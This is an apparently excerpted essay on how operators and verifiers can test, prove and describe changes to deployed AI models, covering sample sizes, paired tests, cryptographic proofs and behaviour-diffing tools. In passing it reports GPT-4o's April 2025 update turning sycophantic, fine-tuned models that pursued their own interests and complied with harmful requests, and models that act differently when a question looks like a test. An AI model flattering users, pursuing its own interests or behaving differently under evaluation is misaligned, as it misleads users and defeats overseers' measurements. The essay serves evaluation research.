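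The operator should choose the suite, the scoring rule and the number of runs before it sees any results. Otherwise it can keep the questions that make the change look harmless, perhaps without meaning to. The operator can use the configuration log to prove the timing. If it records a hash of the suite there a week before the change, it can't swap questions afterwards without detection.

Both versions should then answer the same questions under the same conditions, including hardware and temperature. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with true-or-false questions. At normal temperature, a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions from one third to one, so it scores 67% on average. At temperature zero, it always gives its more probable answer and scores 75%. A tester who ran the old version at normal temperature and the new one at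 zero would record an eight-point improvement even if the model had not changed.

A null test shows how much of a measured difference between versions is noise. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) compares two independent samples of answers from the same model as if they came from different versions. The measured difference should be close to zero. Kaplan uses another model to grade the answers and argues that the grader's biases mostly cancel if it grades both versions in the same way. They do not cancel if the behaviour changes only in ways the grader can't recognize.

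Operators also need to report the answers they could not score. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, tested a small Llama model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. It scored 51.4%, or 57.4% when they left out the answers their software could not interpret. An operator that counted such answers as wrong for the old version and left them out for the new one could report a six-point gain even if both versions gave the same answers. Treating crashes and timeouts differently for the two versions could also create a false gain.

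Finally, the suite has to cover the behaviour the verifier cares about, and the operator has to report that result separately, because an overall score can hide a loss in one area, such as doses for children. Kaplan trained two open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The models then pursued their own interests more and complied more with harmful requests, but a single overall score would not have shown the change.

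One of these models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers seemed unaffected even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. When Kaplan turned reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share increased. Operators sometimes reduce reasoning to save time and money. The experiment used small models and deliberately harmful training, but it suggests that a safety result logged before such a change may not hold after it.

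### How many questions a comparison needs

Even a fair test gives a slightly different score with a different set of questions. Suppose a new build lowers the service's success rate on some type of task from 70% to 67%. By convention, the operator might want an 80% chance of detecting this fall (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction when nothing has changed (its significance level). For one answer per question, Miller's formula for the number of questions n amounts to

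n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ d²

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The difference to detect, d, is 0.03, and V is the variance of the difference in score on a single question.

If the operator draws separate questions for each version, V is the sum of the two versions' variances, 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33, or about 0.43. The test then needs about 3,760 questions per version.

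The operator needs far fewer answers if it gives both versions the same questions, because a hard question is usually hard for both. Suppose the outcome differs on 10% of questions, where only the old version is right on 6.5% and only the new version is right on 3.5%. V is then 0.10 − 0.03², or about 0.099, and n is about 865, so the operator has to collect 1,730 answers instead of 7,520.

McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists as the paired test for pass-or-fail results, uses only the questions on which the two builds' outcomes differ. Outcomes would differ on about 86 of 865 questions, with 56 lost and 30 gained. If the builds were equally good, each of the 86 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and a split this uneven would be rare.

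The saving shrinks if the model's answers vary a lot from one attempt to the next. If outcomes differed on 30% of questions, the operator would need about 2,600. Asking each question several times reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest difference that a suite of 198 questions can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 points with ten.

A large suite can also contain less information than its size suggests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages of text, and a model that misunderstands a passage may fail every question about it. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error (the typical chance error in a score) tripled, which is equivalent to having a ninth as many independent questions. For the same reason, Kaplan treats six paraphrases of a question as one item.

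Many published comparisons do not meet these standards. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such calculations, a two-point gap between models on a few thousand questions is often small enough to be due to chance. In one public ranking it re-analyses, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

### What "no significant regression" means

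An operator may report only that a change caused "no significant regression". If performance didn't change, the test described above gives that result 97.5% of the time, since half of its 5% false alarms are apparent improvements. But a small suite will also usually give that result when performance has fallen. The table shows how often this happens for the fall from 70% to 67%, assuming again that outcomes differ on 10% of shared questions.

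| Suite | Chance of detecting the fall | Likelihood ratio of "no significant regression" |
|---|---|---|
| 200 separate questions per version | 9% | 0.93 |
| 200 questions, both versions | 27% | 0.75 |
| 865 questions, both versions | 80% | 0.21 |

A verifier who gave such a fall a 2% chance should lower that estimate to 1.9% after the first test, 1.5% after the second and 0.4% after the third. An entry that omits the test's size and design could describe any of the three tests. The 25-word limit in Claude Code passed weeks of testing with "no regressions", but Anthropic published no details of those tests, so outsiders can't tell whether they were too small or covered the wrong tasks.

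A non-inferiority test, a method familiar from drug trials, requires the operator to show that a change lowers the score by no more than a margin set in advance. The change passes only if the confidence interval excludes a larger fall. Suppose the old and new builds get the same score but have different outcomes on 10% of questions. The 95% confidence interval includes falls of up to 4.4 points with 200 questions, and up to 2.1 points with 865. Neither test shows a significant regression, but with a margin of three points, the change passes only on the 865-question test.

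This gives the operator a reason to run a bigger test, whereas a result of "no significant regression" is easiest to get from a small one. Kaplan applies a similar idea to changes in either direction. He sets the bounds in advance and, when he detects no drift, states how large a change could have gone undetected.

The right margin depends on how much a worse result matters, which statistics can't determine. Losing three points on a coding test may be acceptable, but if a refusal classifier misses 5% of harmful requests, a three-point increase to 8% would mean 60% more misses. Stricter margins also require more test questions. With a one-point margin, both versions would need to answer about 7,850 questions for an unchanged build to have an 80% chance of passing.

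Small losses can also add up. If a check allows drops of up to three points, ten successive changes could each lower the score by two points and pass, leaving it 20 points lower. The operator can catch this by comparing each new version with a fixed older one as well as with the one just before it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had many favourable evaluation results when it updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, but the new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

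Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares how two groups of users respond to different versions. The small number of users who were given the new model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.

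Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

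OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. A good score in mathematics is about equally likely whether or not a model flatters people, so its likelihood ratio for sycophancy is close to 1. The A/B test may have been misleading. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and if people enjoy flattery, approval is somewhat more likely to rise when a model has become sycophantic. The testers' unease was better evidence about sycophancy, though nobody had quantified it.

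The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change added a reward signal, a score that the model is trained to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account gives results for the changes tested separately, so an outsider can't judge how much each contributed.

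Readers would have learned more about this update from a logged line saying "sycophancy: not tested" than from all of its test scores, which would have reassured them. OpenAI admitted that it had said too little in its release notes, and promised to include known limitations with future incremental updates. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a future launch on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests looked good.

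### Separating the effects of several changes

Logged changes are hard to tell apart when they affect users at around the same time. Anthropic traced the complaints about Claude Code in March and April 2026 to three changes:

| Change | In effect | What Anthropic found or users reported |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
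| Caching bug that deleted old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| 25-word limit between tool calls | 16 to 20 April | 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic's tests had correctly predicted the direction of the first effect. At medium effort, Claude was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. The company explained the change in the product and let users switch back, though most kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the decision after users complained. It had misjudged whether they would accept the loss in intelligence that its tests had measured.

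A user whose results got worse on 28 March could have been affected by the lower effort setting, the caching bug or both. Someone who complained in early March and again on 17 April might have assumed the same problem had returned. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Even with a dated log, users would have needed tests to identify the cause.

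Removal tests, or ablations, can reveal harm that separate tests miss, because the operator undoes one change and leaves the others in place. Suppose an operator makes changes X and Y, and consider two ways in which they might lower a score (all figures invented):

| Version tested | X and Y do harm only together | Either one does all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 70% | 70% |
| X only | 70% | 66% |
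| Y only | 70% | 66% |
| Both changes | 66% | 66% |

If the two changes do harm only together, testing each one alone shows no drop, but removing either from the combined version restores the four lost points. If each change can cause the whole drop by itself, removing just one leaves the score at 66%, and an engineer who relied on removal tests might wrongly clear both.

The operator has to test all four versions to distinguish these cases. Three changes have eight combinations and ten have 1,024, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. The operator can reduce the problem by releasing changes one at a time, or by assigning them to random groups of users so that each change reaches some people who don't get the other changes.

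### Linking a result to the version in service

Evaluation results don't help a verifier if the operator tested one version and serves another. Binding is a checkable link between a result and the exact configuration that the operator tested and is serving. Abraham and Bucknall looked for such links when they compiled their Silent Updates Scorecard, a set of 29 questions about what model providers disclose. They checked nine companies that offer their own models through an API.

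| Practice | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Publish quantitative safety metrics | 7 |
| Document how to request one fixed version | 5 |
| Name the exact version that they evaluated | 1, in part |
| Let an outsider trace an API response to the evaluation of that version | 0 |

OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives detailed scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but it does not state which of the dated versions in the API, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", produced them. An auditor who wanted to repeat the tests would have to guess which version to use.

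Anthropic is the only partial success. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic says the evaluations used the final released version. But some of the report's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, some without safeguards. Those figures don't describe the version users reach, though reporting the highest result may be a sensible way to avoid underestimating danger.

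Outsiders might try to run their own tests instead, but Abraham and Bucknall judged that the terms of six of the nine providers restrict this. Cohere explicitly bans benchmarking, while the other five have broader clauses about competing products that could cover it.

One person assigned all the Scorecard's scores, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported them but did not score the providers independently. The paper also gives two different figures for how many of the nine providers document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, four in the text and three in the score beside it. Neither weakness is likely to explain the zero for tracing a response to its evaluation, because the researchers specifically searched for counterexamples. Their finding concerns public information, and the companies may keep better records internally.

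A verifier also needs to know which service the operator tested the model on. Microsoft's Azure adds content filters to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. The hosting company Together AI states the numerical precision at which it serves the open model gpt-oss-120b, but its competitor Groq does not. A safety score from one of these services may not apply to another that uses the same model name.

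An evaluation result attached to a configuration change has to identify the system prompt, classifiers, thresholds, settings and serving build as well as the model's weights. Entries A, B and C all leave the weights unchanged, so a result linked only to the weights' hash would seem equally valid before and after each change. The result should also include hashes of the test questions and the scoring program, so that nobody can later substitute an easier test unnoticed.

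Replicate, another hosting company, already identifies each deployment by a hash of its content and keeps older versions available. Someone who records the hash with a test result can later repeat the test on the same version. But when an operator tests its own service privately and publishes a hash with the score, readers still have to trust that it tested that version.

### Proving that the test took place

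A zero-knowledge proof can replace some of that trust with mathematics. It lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied the idea to model evaluations. The process has four steps:

1. The operator publishes a hash of the secret weights.
2. Software converts the model's calculations into a large set of equations.
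3. For each test question, the operator produces a proof that the weights with this hash gave the recorded answer.
4. A further proof can combine the answers and reveal only the final score.

The verifier checks the proofs without seeing the weights. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes such a scheme, in which a valid proof shows that the reported score comes from the committed model and the declared test set. South and colleagues add a check on the live service, in which a user can challenge the operator to prove that a particular answer came from weights with the same hash. Each proof covers only one answer, but random challenges would make it risky for the operator to serve a different model.

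Such proofs used to be impractically slow for large models. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds, about 46 minutes, to prove one inference by a language model with 250,000 parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-7B, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds with zkLLM, an older system. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents.

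At that speed, an operator could prove the paired test of 865 questions in about 44 hours on one GPU, for roughly $111, if each question and its answer took 4,096 tokens. That expense would be modest for an important change, but the proof would take too long for a change that has to go live within the hour.

Sable has two drawbacks for a commercial service. It is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. It also proves a version of the model that calculates entirely in whole numbers, because ordinary GPU arithmetic doesn't give exactly repeatable results. For Qwen2.5-32B, this version and the usual 16-bit model have the same most probable next token at 86.3% of positions. If an operator proved the whole-number version but served the 16-bit one, the proof would be valid but wouldn't apply to the model being served.

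Anthropic's system FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it can prove the output of a model with 400 billion parameters, and processes about 111 tokens a second on one GPU. But by default each proof checks only one token, the most probable next token after a passage of 1,024 tokens, and the system does not check random sampling. That could be enough for a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter, but not for a test of how a chatbot handles a long conversation.

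Running the evaluation in attested hardware takes much less computation. In Schnabl and colleagues' scheme, the operator loads its encrypted model into a protected environment and an auditor loads the encrypted test. Neither sees the other's material. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The parties publish this statement in a transparency log. When a user later opens a session, the protected environment checks that the loaded model's hash matches the one in the log.

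Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter model on protected CPUs at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same model cost $2.61 on unprotected CPUs, and a less compressed version cost $0.12 on a GPU. They report that the protected test cost 2.2 times as much as unprotected CPUs and 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but the second figure compares unprotected CPUs with the GPU. By their own prices, the protected test cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

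Most of that penalty came from not using a GPU, and newer GPUs can run in protected mode. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that protection reduced throughput by 1 to 3% on a well-configured system, but by 30 to 40% with standard software settings. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so independent measurements would be welcome. Verifiers also have to trust the hardware maker, which they would not have to do with a mathematical proof.

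Neither method improves the test itself. South and colleagues write that a verifiable evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". OpenAI could have proved every favourable score it had for GPT-4o in April 2025, but the evaluations still would not have tested for sycophancy. Proving a score doesn't show whether the model saw the questions in training. Kaplan also notes that a model can invalidate any measurement of its behaviour if it behaves differently when a question looks like a test.

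### Selective reporting and tuning to the suite

An operator can also mislead readers by publishing only some of its results, even if those results are genuine. Suppose it runs five suites with independent errors, each with a 50% chance of flagging a harmful change and a 2.5% chance of flagging a harmless one. If it publishes all five results and all are clean, the likelihood ratio for harm is about 0.04, which is very reassuring. If it picks one clean result to publish and hides the rest, the ratio is about 0.97, because even a harmful change would pass at least one suite 97% of the time.

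The reader of the second entry sees a clean result and can't tell that four others are missing. Proofs and attested hardware don't prevent this, because the operator can choose which statements to publish. Requiring the operator to list its planned tests in the log before running them helps, because readers can then see that a result is missing and ask why.

Tuning a configuration to the test suite is harder to spot. Abraham and Bucknall, discussing thresholds that would trigger disclosure, warn that providers may optimize for the reference tests while behaviour changes elsewhere. This can happen without intent to deceive. If an engineer tries 20 equally good wordings of a prompt on the same 865 questions and keeps the one with the highest score, it will probably appear one or two points better than the old prompt by luck alone, and the gain will disappear on new questions.

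Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, though they expect this to reduce the problem, not eliminate it. Attested hardware would let an auditor run a private test without showing it to the operator. The public couldn't inspect the questions either, so the auditor would have to describe what they covered in enough detail for readers to see what was missing.

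Two reporting standards from 2025 could make such omissions easier to see. Abraham and Bucknall describe Audit Cards as a proposed structure for reporting an evaluation's context and methods, and STREAM as a standard for reporting tests of advanced models' capabilities. STREAM's first version covers chemistry and biology. If a form has a space for the number of questions or the version tested, readers notice when the operator leaves it blank. An entry about a change would also need paired results, which compare the answers to each question before and after the change. A verifier learns more from "56 questions lost and 30 gained" than from "70% → 67%", and could use a list of the 56 to see whether they all concerned the same topic.

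## Written reasons and summaries of changed behaviour

An entry that lists 56 lost questions still leaves the reader to work out what those questions have in common and why the operator accepted the loss. The operator can explain in words, and it can make three quite different kinds of statement:

| Kind of statement | Example for entry B | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale: why the operator acted | "Nurses complained that we blocked questions about overdoses." | Evidence that the operator had another reason |
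| Behaviour summary: how answers differ | "The service now answers most questions about toxic doses of common medicines." | Putting such questions to both versions |
| Prediction: what a later test will find | "In June's test, the classifier will miss fewer than 13% of harmful requests." | June's result |

Readers can easily mistake the stated purpose of a change for its effect. "We raised the threshold to reduce false alarms" states a purpose, but many people will take it as a report that false alarms fell. An operator can be honest about its purpose and still be wrong about the effect. Anthropic meant its March 2026 caching change to save users money, but a bug in it probably made some of them reach their usage limits sooner.

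### Reasons that cost nothing to write

Suppose an operator writes "routine maintenance" next to 90% of its harmless changes and 85% of its harmful ones. The phrase then has a likelihood ratio of 0.94 for harm, so a verifier who put the chance of harm at 2% should lower it to 1.9%. The operator may not be lying when it describes a harmful change this way, because most harmful changes are accidents and the engineer who writes the entry usually believes the change is routine.

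Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a well-informed sender and a receiver whose response affects them both. In every equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals, in effect, only which interval contains the truth.

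Suppose, for example, that a change can do any amount of harm from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and that the operator wants readers to believe the harm is 0.1 lower than it is. If readers trusted exact figures, an operator whose change did 0.7 of harm would write 0.6. Readers would learn to add 0.1, the operator would then write 0.5, and soon readers could learn nothing from the figures.

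Two vague words can remain credible even when the operator wants readers to believe the harm is 0.1 lower than it is. Suppose it writes "minor" for harm below 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and "significant" for harm above that. Readers will estimate the harm at the middle of each interval, which is 0.35 for "minor" and 0.85 for "significant". When the harm is exactly 0.7, the operator wants readers to believe 0.6, which is halfway between the two estimates, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Below 0.7, "minor" brings readers closer to the figure the operator wants them to believe, and above 0.7 "significant" does, so it has no reason to misuse the words. Three words would not remain credible with this much bias. If the operator wanted readers to believe a figure 0.25 too low, it would write "minor" every time.

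The value of a stated reason therefore depends on how closely the operator's interests match the users'. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, if sender and receiver want the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything, and if their interests are exactly opposed, the messages are uninformative. Operators and users are somewhere in between, since both want a service that works, but the operator also pays for the computing and suffers from bad publicity.

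An operator's statement is stronger evidence when it embarrasses the operator. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its new cyber classifier would flag harmless requests more often, and a company has little to gain from inventing this. If operators admitted a loss after 30% of the changes that caused one and 1% of the changes that didn't, an admission would have a likelihood ratio of 30, meaning it would multiply the odds that the change caused a loss by 30.

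Specific reasons are also more useful than vague ones because people can contradict them. If the operator writes "fixes a crash on requests over 50,000 words", a user with long documents can say whether the crashes stopped, and an employee who knows of another motive can leak it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to communication in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Most operators fall somewhere in between because lying risks leaks, fines and angry customers. A specific reason also suggests what to test. A verifier who reads that a new build "reduces the cost of long answers" would start by testing long answers.

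### When silence counts against the operator

Outsiders can sometimes check test results, unlike reasons. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that when claims are verifiable, people will take silence as bad news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains this "unraveling" argument. The firm with the most favourable information discloses it, so people can infer that any silent firm has less favourable information. The firm with the next most favourable information then discloses too, and so on down.

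Suppose a change lowers a safety score by 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 points, with equal probability, and the operator knows which. If operators never published results, readers would assume the average loss of 2 points, so operators with a loss of 0 or 1 would gain by publishing. Readers would then take silence to mean a loss of 2, 3 or 4 points, which average 3, so operators with a loss of 2 would publish too. The remaining losses, 3 and 4, average 3.5, so operators with a loss of 3 would also publish. Only operators with a loss of 4 would stay silent, and readers could infer that loss from their silence.

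The argument that a regulator would hardly need to require disclosure depends on several premises that often don't hold for configuration logs.

An outside reader can rely on an operator's claim only if the operator could not have lied about it. A test score can meet this condition if a proof or attested hardware links it to the served version, but hardly any operator provides such a link. A written reason cannot meet it, since no document can prove what a company's real reason was. An operator that gives no reason has therefore withheld very little, because it could have written anything.

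The operator must also have the information, and readers must know that it does. Suppose half of all operators never ran the test, and readers can't tell which half. In the example, operators with a loss of 0, 1 or 2 points still publish, but readers can't distinguish those with a loss of 3 or 4 from those with no result. Readers therefore estimate a loss of 2.4 points for any operator that publishes nothing, which makes one that lost 4 points look much better than it should. When OpenAI said nothing about sycophancy in GPT-4o in April 2025, it had no score to withhold, because it had not tested for sycophancy. An operator that logs its planned tests in advance can no longer excuse its silence by implying that it never planned to test.

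Silence suggests a bad result only if disclosure does not harm the operator. A published weakness may help attackers, and a detailed result may help competitors, so an operator may stay silent about good results too.

Silence is a reliable sign of bad news only if readers agree on what counts as good news. *Silence is Safest* is about audiences whose preferences the sender does not know. If the operator in entry B announces that it now blocks far fewer requests, programmers and biology students will be pleased, while a regulator may worry about what gets through. Announcing either fewer or more blocked requests could anger somebody, so the operator may have stayed silent simply because it did not know who would be reading.

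Finally, readers have to notice the silence. Someone who never opens the log will not mark the operator down for an empty field.

### The reasoning-effort change of March 2026

An operator can give an honest reason for a change, disclose an unwelcome test result and still misjudge the change. Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long Claude thinks before it answers. Longer thinking generally produces better work, but it takes more time and uses more of the customer's allowance. When Anthropic brought Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February 2026, it set the default effort to high. Some users then reported that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen.

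On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium and explained why in a message inside the product. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium, but none of the very long delays.

Few log entries would contain as much information as that message and those test results. Users still complained, and Anthropic first made the setting more visible by adding startup notices and an on-screen selector. On 7 April it reversed the change, which it later called "the wrong tradeoff". By late April the newer Opus 4.7 defaulted to "xhigh", a step above the setting that had caused the original complaints.

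Neither the reason Anthropic gave nor its tests could establish whether shorter waits were worth slightly worse answers. Users told the company they would rather have the more intelligent setting by default and choose less effort for simple tasks. Most of them had kept medium, which was weak evidence of approval because people often leave a default alone even if they dislike the results. "Slightly" was also hard to interpret without figures, since a small average loss could include a large one on the hard tasks people care about most.

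The reason may also have been true but incomplete. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* connects changes like this one with a shortage of computing power across the industry, and reports a 48% rise in the hourly price of GPUs. In its account, Anthropic mentions delays and customers' usage limits, but not its own costs. Less thinking would also have saved the company computing power. That doesn't show that cost was a motive, and a reader of the log could not have found out whether it was.

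Anthropic has since opened an X account, @ClaudeDevs, to explain product decisions and the reasoning behind them in depth. Users will probably welcome this, although in March they were told the reason and objected to the decision itself.

### What written accounts leave out

Programmers have long attached a short note, called a commit message, to each change they make. *How do Machine Learning Models Change? (2024)* gives examples from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The commit title "Add clip_sample=False to scheduler to make model compatible with DDIM" gives both the change and the reason. Other titles, such as "Safetensor added" and "Update quantized gemm kernel", give only the change.

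A GEMM kernel is the code that multiplies matrices, and the researchers classify that update as one meant to improve performance. The title omits this purpose. It also omits what a user of the model would most want to know, that new arithmetic code can change the rounding and therefore some of the answers. An operator could have a language model write fuller messages, but if the model is given only the diff, its stated reason for the change will be a guess, and it can describe the effect on answers no better than any other reader of the diff.

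Accounts written for the public also have large gaps. *Silent Revision (2026)* compared successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out how companies will handle dangerous capabilities. In eight cases the developer had published its own account of the revision. These accounts omitted 118 of 392 material changes and disclosed another 134 only in part, leaving about 36% fully disclosed.

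Whether the developer wrote a narrative or a list made little difference. Narratives left 70% of changes wholly or partly unannounced and lists left 61%, a gap that could easily be due to chance with only eight cases. Microsoft's list had six items for 21 material changes and left 86% of them wholly or partly unannounced. OpenAI's list had twelve items for 42 changes and left 57% wholly or partly unannounced. In one revision, the developer removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and its account of the changes never mentioned the removal.

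These documents were public, so anyone could have caught the omissions by comparing the two versions. Anthropic made that comparison easy for version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy by publishing a redline, a copy with every change from version 3.0 marked. The redline showed all five material changes, but the accompanying changelog and version history left out two. Readers can therefore use a written account to help them follow a diff, but it is a poor replacement for one.

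### How people and models produce behaviour summaries

The writer of a behaviour summary starts from the service's answers instead of the diff. The usual method has three steps:

1. Send the same prompts to the old and new versions, and set some of the paired answers aside.
2. Have people or a model read the remaining pairs and propose differences, such as "the new version gives fewer examples".
3. Test each proposal on the pairs set aside, without telling the judge which version wrote which answer.

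The last step is necessary because any two large collections of text will differ in many ways by chance. A real difference should also appear in answers that nobody looked at when proposing it.

In *Model ChangeLists*, an early and influential paper on the idea, Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024) proposed that operators publish a ChangeList, a searchable list of the kinds of input on which a service has got better or worse. They complained that operators' release notes were too terse to be useful. Microsoft, for example, had described one update to its image service as "general performance and AI quality improvements".

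To summarise how an update changed a service's behaviour, software groups similar inputs on which the old and new versions perform differently and suggests a name for each group. People then check some of the examples, because a group labelled "historic photos" might contain mostly modern black-and-white ones. Researchers have done this for updates to three image-tagging services and three language models.

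The image services showed 63 significant declines on particular groups of pictures. Google's service improved on average, but its accuracy in detecting stop signs fell by more than 60 percentage points. Its accuracy in tagging people fell by 40.9 points when they were playing baseball and by 17.7 points in black-and-white photographs. The decline on black-and-white photographs would matter to a newspaper that used the service to search its archive. One of OpenAI's language models gained 3.8 points on average, but it got worse on 14% of questions while improving on 21.2%. The declines on particular question topics were too small to distinguish from chance.

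Even so, the lists left most of the change unexplained. On the three image services, the groups accounted for 5.3% to 16.7% of the variation in how results changed from one picture to the next. The researchers also interviewed eight professionals, including engineers and product managers. All eight said a ChangeList could persuade them not to adopt an update, though one doubted that operators would keep the old version running for them.

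Later tools use language models to propose and test differences in free-form answers. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues ran an experiment close to the situation in entry A (*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, 2026). They gave a Gemini model a personality through a hidden instruction, then had their tool compare its answers with the original model's. They tried 36 personalities four times each.

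In all 144 runs, at least one confirmed difference matched the planted personality, even though the tool was given only prompts about other subjects. When the researchers gave their judge one answer from each version, a confirmed difference typically let the judge tell the versions apart 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On prompts about subjects other than the one that had suggested the difference, the figure was 88%.

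The same tool found side effects that nobody had planted. The researchers edited ten facts directly in the weights of a Llama model, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. A standard personality test based on yes-or-no answers showed almost no change, but the tool reported that the edited model often digressed into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and tended to describe entertainers as political figures. Proposing and testing each difference cost about nine cents.

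*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of tool for describing how models' behaviour differs. One uses a language model to read pairs of answers and describe the differences, and the other uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The study generated descriptions from 1,000 real user prompts and tested them on 500 more. The two tools were about equally accurate, but their descriptions differed in level of detail. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model described the newer one as using tables to organize information, while the autoencoder detected more pipe and hyphen characters, which make up such tables.

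Both were right. Kempf and colleagues checked by other means and found that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, a change Google had not documented. An outsider can therefore write a useful summary without the operator's help if both versions are available. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) goes into much finer detail, looking for types of wording that one model predicts better than another, such as "were" in "if you were". That detail may interest a researcher, but few users would want it in a log.

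### False differences and missed ones

A language model asked to find differences will nearly always propose some, so a summary without the third step can consist largely of false claims. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in tools that look for patterns in a single model's behaviour. For several existing methods, the false discovery rate, which is the average share of reported patterns that are not real, was between 40% and 95%. At 40%, a summary with ten claims would contain about four false ones that readers could not distinguish from the rest.

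Madras and colleagues reduce the rate by making each pattern accumulate evidence. Every pattern starts with a score of 1. After each batch of new answers, a statistical test gives a p-value p, the probability of a result at least that strong if the pattern is not real. The tool then multiplies the score by

κ × p^(κ−1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the score by 5, while an unremarkable 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. The score of a false pattern will average no more than 1, so a high score is hard to reach by luck.

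The required score also depends on how many patterns the tool has tried. If it tests 20 patterns and allows a false discovery rate of 10%, it may report the top four only if each scores at least 50. Three batches with p-values of 0.01 would be enough, because each multiplies the score by 5, giving 125. Two would give only 25. When the researchers added a basic version of this procedure to the existing methods, the false discovery rate fell to around the 10% target, but the methods also found 36% fewer real patterns. DISCO, their improved version, is meant to recover some of that loss.

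A summary can pass the test on unseen answers and still mislead, because one proposed difference often combines several claims. Consider the sentence "The new version is more formal and more willing to recommend high doses." A judge could identify the new version by its formality alone, so the claim about doses would pass even if it were false. Pope and colleagues warn that a confirmed difference need not be accurate in every clause. An operator should split such sentences and test each claim separately, especially when one concerns safety.

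Missed differences are harder to deal with, because a test can only check a difference that someone has proposed. Kempf and colleagues also compared a small Gemma model with a version fine-tuned to assume that its user was female. Neither tool detected the assumption. Both correctly reported that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, but this was only a side effect of the training. The assumption never appeared in the answers, partly because few of the prompts gave it a chance to.

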